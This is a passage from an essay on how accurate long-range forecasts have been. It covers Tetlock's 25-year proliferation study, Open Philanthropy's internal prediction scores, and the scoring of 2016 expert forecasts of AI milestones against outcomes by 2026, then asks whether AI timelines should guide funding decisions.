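The researchers also projected the scores further into the future. After a little over 50 years, the projected border forecasts are no better than answering 50% every time, while the proliferation experts still do better than that after 100 years. But 50% is a poor guess for rare events. Always predicting no change would have beaten it at every horizon in the study, so the projection gives little support to century-long forecasts.

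### How the study fares against the seven reasons

The study largely overcomes the first four of Muehlhauser's seven problems. Its wording was mostly precise, particularly the requirement for a declared and tested nuclear weapon, but border changes were harder to score. When the researchers counted the disputed China–India border as changed, both groups' 25-year scores worsened from .15 to .17. Missing data were not a serious problem, because nuclear tests and new states are publicly recorded. The forecasters gave numerical probabilities, though on a coarse scale. Their forecasts could be compared with several baselines, including forecasts by non-experts who answered the same questions at the time.

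The participants had some incentive to be accurate, since they were taking part in a forecasting study rather than writing a report that nobody would check, and the researchers scored their answers with proper scoring rules. But the participants were anonymous and hurried, and had little to gain from being right about 2022.

It remains unclear whether a career in nuclear policy made people better forecasters. Nobody can randomly assign careers, and those who chose this one may have differed from the others in ways that also improved their forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues describe their hypotheses as purely correlational. They suggest a future experiment that would give some forecasters a checklist, so that researchers would know what caused any improvement. The checklist's questions would include whether a country has the means to build a bomb and whether its leaders think the benefits of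 having one outweigh the drawbacks.

The study also doesn't settle whether its lessons would transfer to grantmaking. It contains more than 2,000 25-year forecasts, but they cover only two subjects, and Muehlhauser wanted a more varied collection. Grantmakers also need conditional forecasts of what will happen with and without a grant, and the study's participants made none. Poast thinks good theories produce conditional forecasts anyway. His example is John Mearsheimer's 1990 prediction that Europe would return to instability if NATO dissolved, which Poast calls "actually quite accurate" because NATO survived. It would be fairer to call the prediction untested, like any conditional forecast whose condition is never met.

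### The foundation's own record

The foundation's own forecasts should be the most relevant to its decisions, but most cover short periods. According to Prieto, its staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of these, 1,345 were ready to score, and staff had marked 743 as true or false. Typical examples were a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date, and an 80% chance that the foundation would want to renew a grant.

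The average Brier score was .217. About half the predictions came true, and answering 50% every time would have scored about .250, so the foundation did only modestly better than that. Its discrimination was also low, at .037 out of a possible .250. Staff were fairly well calibrated, except when they were most confident. Events they considered more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, although there were just eight such predictions. Events they gave an average chance of 6% happened 12% of the time.

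Muehlhauser suspected that staff were better at calibration than discrimination because people can improve their calibration by reflecting on how much they know. To discriminate, they have to study the question, and staff usually spent only seconds or minutes on each forecast.

Prieto found no clear relationship between accuracy and horizon, but he did not conclude that distant events are as easy to predict as near ones. Staff chose their own questions and may have avoided long-range ones that looked too hard. He noticed a similar pattern on PredictionBook, a site where users choose what to forecast and where scores tended to be better at longer horizons. In the Good Judgment Project, where others set the questions, accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened. Staff also judged their own predictions, and many overdue ones had not yet been judged, so the scored sample may not be typical.

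Only 13% of the predictions had horizons of four years or more, and no ten-year forecast had come due when Prieto did his analysis. Coefficient Giving still uses forecasting internally, but the 2022 figures appear to be the latest it has published.

### Avoiding the wait

Tetlock and colleagues have suggested a new tournament running from 2024 to 2049. Some readers of the 2019 review looked for ways to learn sooner how good long-range forecasts are. One argued that if forecasters are well calibrated, we can tell how well they distinguish events that will happen from those that won't as soon as they give their probabilities. A calibrated forecaster who gives every event either 90% or 10% can expect a Brier score of 0.09, while one who always says 50% can expect 0.25. We would need to wait for the outcomes only to check calibration, and the reader thought forecasters might stay well calibrated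 over long periods.

The evidence that long-range forecasts can be well calibrated is encouraging but thin. In Expert Political Judgment, experts' calibration was hardly worse for long-term forecasts than for short-term ones. In the 25-year study, forecasters overestimated the overall rate of proliferation by about six percentage points and underestimated the rate of border changes by about three. But one large shock, such as a nuclear war, could make many forecasts wrong at once, and no one could foresee that from good calibration in a calm period.

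Another reader wondered why researchers don't describe a historical situation to people and ask them to forecast what happened next. A test like this could cover 25 years in an afternoon. The participants must not already know the outcome, but the reader thought this could be arranged, perhaps because few people know much about most periods of history. A harder problem is that whoever writes the description does know the outcome, and would find it difficult, when choosing which facts about, say, 1890 to include, not to favor the ones that later mattered.

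## What the evidence means for forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

Muehlhauser's 2019 review does not discuss AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach given levels of ability. Its only example about AI is the 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Any conclusions about AI timelines drawn from the review are therefore inferences, but Muehlhauser had reached similar conclusions in earlier writing on the subject.

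While running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Muehlhauser warned in the institute's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013) that major disruptions could upset any forecast spanning decades. Progress could slow if computing stopped getting cheaper or people decided that advanced AI was too dangerous to build. It could speed up if neuroscientists worked out the brain's algorithms or AI became profitable enough to attract far more investment.

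In a study for Open Philanthropy, last updated in July 2016, Muehlhauser asked what was known about AI timelines and answered "Very little." One difficulty was that forecasters rarely said what they were forecasting, so he suggested a definition: a machine that could do 95% of the occupations on a US government list as well as the median paid worker, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the cost. He was confident that no such machine would exist within ten years, and his 70% interval ran from 10 to 120 years. Ten years have now passed and he appears to have been right, though partly because the list includes nurses, plumbers and many others who work with their hands.

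Muehlhauser also examined a common argument that today's forecasts must be too optimistic because earlier ones were. Some early forecasts were far too optimistic. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be tackling the hardest problems in science by 1978. But Muehlhauser found that people often exaggerate the early hype. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, and Minsky vehemently denied having said it. Muehlhauser also examined a collection of 65 published forecasts and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He declined to draw strong conclusions from such a narrow sample.

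### Which of the seven problems remain

Modern surveys ask forecasters how confident they are. In 1972, 27% of 67 computer scientists expected human-level machines within 20 years, but nobody seems to have asked how sure they were. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked 352 machine learning researchers for probabilities tied to dates. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" within 45 years, or by 2061.

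Human-level AI is still difficult to define. Grace and colleagues defined it as machines that can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". When they instead asked some respondents about machines that could do every occupation, the combined forecast was later, at 2138. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. The gap was widest among respondents who gave probabilities for set dates. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median probability they gave for human-level AI within 20 years was 10% when the question was about tasks and 0.01% when it was about occupations.

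The incentives were weak too. Researchers were paid for completing a confidential 12-minute survey, and nobody offered them anything for being right about 2061.

There is also no agreed baseline, because human-level AI has never arrived before. The economist Robin Hanson asks researchers what fraction of the distance to human-level ability their subfield has covered since they joined it, then assumes that progress continues at the same rate. A researcher whose subfield has covered a tenth of the distance in 20 years would expect to wait another 180 years. Hanson found that this method gave much later dates than asking people directly. Extending trends in computing power gave dates mostly in the first half or middle of this century.

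It is also unclear why forecasters disagree. Muehlhauser sometimes changed people's minds about one part of their reasoning, such as how much past failures matter, but their overall estimates rarely changed. He therefore suspected that those parts of their reasoning had never determined their estimates, and that the same might be true of his own reasoning and estimates.

### The ten-year forecasts of 2016

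Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower tasks, which gives us a direct test. They invited everyone who published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 21% took part. Each respondent considered four randomly chosen tasks. Some gave the chance that a task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years, while others gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Respondents answered in May and June 2016, so the ten-year forecasts came due in mid-2026.

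The way of asking also affected these answers. Grace (2017) reported that the median respondent gave 16 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of being achieved within ten years under the first way of asking, and 28 under the second. The table shows both sets of answers for four tasks.

| Task | Median chance within ten years | Median year for an even chance | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
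| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 5% | 2051 | Feasible |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | 30% | 2026 | Feasible |
| Routinely devise and prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 5% | 2066 | Open to dispute |
| Beat the best human players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds | 90% | 2020 | Not done by 2023, unclear since |

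The Putnam is a very hard annual exam for undergraduates. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's AI solved all 12 problems of the December 2025 exam, with proofs that a computer can check. The AI solved eight within the time allowed and the other four over the following days. The 2016 question did not mention a time limit. If it had, there would be more room for argument, although several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026.

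The race is almost as clear. In April 2026 a humanoid robot ran the Beijing half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to the Associated Press's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). At that pace it would cover 5 km in about 12 minutes, faster than any human has. The robot ran separately from the humans and over a different distance from the one in the question, so nobody has staged exactly that race. But respondents were told to call a task feasible if a leading lab "could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to, and this task surely qualifies.

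The theorem question is harder to judge. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions by August 2026. The blog had given AI a 20% chance of writing a paper fit for a top journal or conference during 2026, and at first counted this as achieved. Others objected that AI could not yet explain its results well enough to write the paper. That objection matters less for the 2016 question, which was about proofs. But the 2016 question also required AI to work "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself, which it doesn't do when it proves an existing conjecture.

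The Angry Birds forecast is nearly impossible to judge, although the same wording makes the robot race easy to judge. The experts thought Angry Birds the easiest of all the tasks, but AI had still not beaten the best players by 2023. This doesn't show that the task was infeasible, since leading labs may have had other priorities.

These four tasks are not a representative sample, but we can make a rough count of all 32. The median ten-year probabilities add up to a forecast of about 13 completed tasks. Two people scored the survey in 2023, one counting 10 tasks as done and the other 11. Adding the Putnam and the race brings the higher count to 13, and any other tasks that became feasible between 2023 and 2026 would put the total above the forecast. The experts therefore probably underestimated overall progress somewhat, and they were badly wrong about mathematics.

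### Why an early good score was misleading

One of the two scorers, Patrick Levermore (2023) of the research organization Rethink Priorities, used the answers given in years and found a Brier score of 0.21. The experts would have scored 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if 1.5 times sooner. He concluded that they had done fairly well.

The experts' score of 0.21 is less impressive when compared with a base rate, as in Tetlock's 25-year study. Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had been achieved, and giving every task a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. Nobody knew that total in 2016, and Levermore's method of rounding probabilities down counted against the experts. Still, their score is only weak evidence that they could tell which tasks would be achieved first.

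In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the other scorer, the writer Scott Alexander, was at first amazed by the experts' accuracy. Their forecasts were too early about as often as they were too late, and 2023, the year by which they gave AI an even chance of writing a good high school history essay, was exactly right. He then looked at the 2022 survey, in which Grace asked a mostly new group the same questions. This group expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although judges thought it had reached that level in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five milestones that the group had expected to take four to ten years.

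Alexander suspected that many respondents had no model of AI progress and simply chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for a moderately hard problem. People who always say "about six years" will look prescient if they say it six years before the event. Between the two surveys, the median task's expected date moved three years later, halfway between staying the same and slipping a year for every year that passed. This explanation doesn't fit every task, because the experts moved the Putnam date from 2051 to 2027, a large change in the right direction.

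### Extending trends instead of asking people

Grace and colleagues saw reason to hope that experts could foresee AI progress, because progress in many technologies has been regular over long periods even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable. They cited *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), in which J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested how well past costs predict later ones.

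Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts by hindcasting, using data on 53 technologies whose costs had fallen. For each past year, they used only the data available by then to forecast later costs, then compared the forecasts with what happened. With this method, researchers don't have to wait for new forecasts to come due, and knowledge of the outcome can't influence the forecasts because a fixed formula makes them.

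In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and assumes that this rate will continue. If K is the typical size of a shock, the expected squared error after h years is

K²(h + h²/m)

The first term reflects the new shocks that accumulate every year. The second comes from misjudging the underlying rate, which adds error in every year of the forecast. With five years of data, the typical error is about 1.1K after one year, 5.5K after ten and 10K after twenty. If yearly shocks are about 10%, a ten-year forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.7 and a twenty-year forecast by a factor of 2.7. Farmer and Lafond found that the model fitted the hindcasts better when part of each year's shock carried over into the next, which makes long-range errors even larger.

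Muehlhauser couldn't find a measured record like this for forecasts in general. He had excluded such data-rich subjects because he wanted a varied collection, and the exclusion matters for AI too. Forecasters can extend the long record of computing costs, but human-level AI has no such record, so to forecast it from those costs they have to assume how much computation it requires. In 2016 Muehlhauser gave such extrapolations very little weight because estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude and better software could make up for weaker hardware.

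His worry about software was justified. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated when someone could afford enough computation to train transformative AI, and gave even odds that this would happen by 2050. According to a retrospective by Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra was close on both spending and the price of computation, but expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year when the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between a 3.7-fold improvement and a 243-fold one. She based the 30% figure mainly on a single paper about progress on one image-recognition task. By 2022 she had moved her even-odds date to 2040.

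### Forecasts made since 2022

Recent forecasts about AI have mostly been too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts estimated the risks facing humanity. When the institute scored the first questions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. On three benchmarks and a question about the Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI won Olympiad gold in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%.

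Forecasts made in 2026 look too cautious as well. A January post on the Planned Obsolescence blog predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete about half of the software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By early March that already seemed clearly too low. People the blogger respected had thought the January predictions somewhat too bullish, but by August, the blogger estimated, AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists forecast the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. A model was already within the range of their median forecasts on May 8.

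Some forecasts were too high. In a scenario published in 2025, the AI Futures Project predicted a score of 85% on a coding benchmark by the middle of that year, but the best score was 74.5%. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, also from the AI Futures Project, describes a survey whose respondents were about right on 2025's benchmarks but underestimated revenue.

These results help us judge who can forecast AI. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-range questions about world politics, and their skill did not carry over well to AI. But errors in forecasts made one to four years ahead are only partly relevant to forecasts made decades ahead. Many of the errors probably have the same cause, which is that AI progressed faster after 2022 than people expected, so dozens of wrong answers may amount to little more than one mistake. The effect on long-range forecasts also depends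 on the kind of mistake. If progress merely jumped ahead by two years, a forecast for 2060 should move by about two years, but if forecasters misjudged the rate of progress, as Cotra did, the error grows the further ahead they forecast.

The forecasts also differ in subject. Benchmarks are easy to specify, and *Hurtling through 2026* notes that this also makes them easier for AI. It describes AI in August 2026 as far ahead of forecasts in mathematics but nowhere near able to organize a wedding for 100 guests. The disruptions Muehlhauser listed in 2013 also become more likely over several decades. A shortage of money or a political decision to stop could delay AI even if every recent forecast had been too cautious.

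### Whether to use timelines in decisions

Some people conclude that decision-makers need explicit AI timelines even if long-range forecasts have a poor record. Suppose a foundation can either train students who will become senior researchers in 15 years or pay people who can work on AI safety now. Training students looks much worse if advanced AI has an 80% chance of arriving within 15 years than if it has a 10% chance. The foundation's choice therefore depends on an assumption about timing even if nobody states a probability, and leaving the assumption unstated makes it harder for colleagues to question.

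Karnofsky took this approach in *AI Timelines* in 2021. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He accepted that experts had no robust consensus, but didn't think the world should wait for one before preparing.

But explicit numbers can also do harm if people trust them too much. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky alleged that Open Philanthropy had bad AI timelines and that these controlled its funding, and he asked readers to correct him if he was wrong. If he is right, writing the estimates down was not enough to keep the foundation from acting on bad ones.

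The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of human extinction from AI have neither comparable past cases nor an adequate theory, so their probabilities are guesses expressed as numbers. They also think a government that restricts what people may do owes those people reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's intuition doesn't qualify. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

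The argument about missing track records was made against estimates of the probability of extinction, and it is weaker against AI timelines. Nobody can build a track record on extinction, but some forecasts of AI progress can be checked every year, and forecasters can learn from their mistakes. The argument still applies to the last step, from forecasting results on benchmarks and exams to forecasting when human-level AI will arrive, because no track record exists for that.

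Doubting timelines doesn't commit anyone to a particular policy, either. "When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?", from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also says that nobody knows when such AI will arrive. But because Yudkowsky and Soares consider the technology lethal, they conclude that the world must act without knowing the date.

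How useful a timeline is therefore depends on the decision it informs. A foundation that would make the same grant whether advanced AI were 5 or 40 years away doesn't need a forecast. If the grant would depend on the timeline, the foundation can estimate the cutoff, perhaps 15 years, and ask forecasters how likely advanced AI is to arrive before then. This seems to be rare. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Nuño Sempere (2023) observes that forecasting questions about AI have seldom been tied to specific decisions, even though modern forecasting research began as an effort to make intelligence reports more useful to the people who acted on them.
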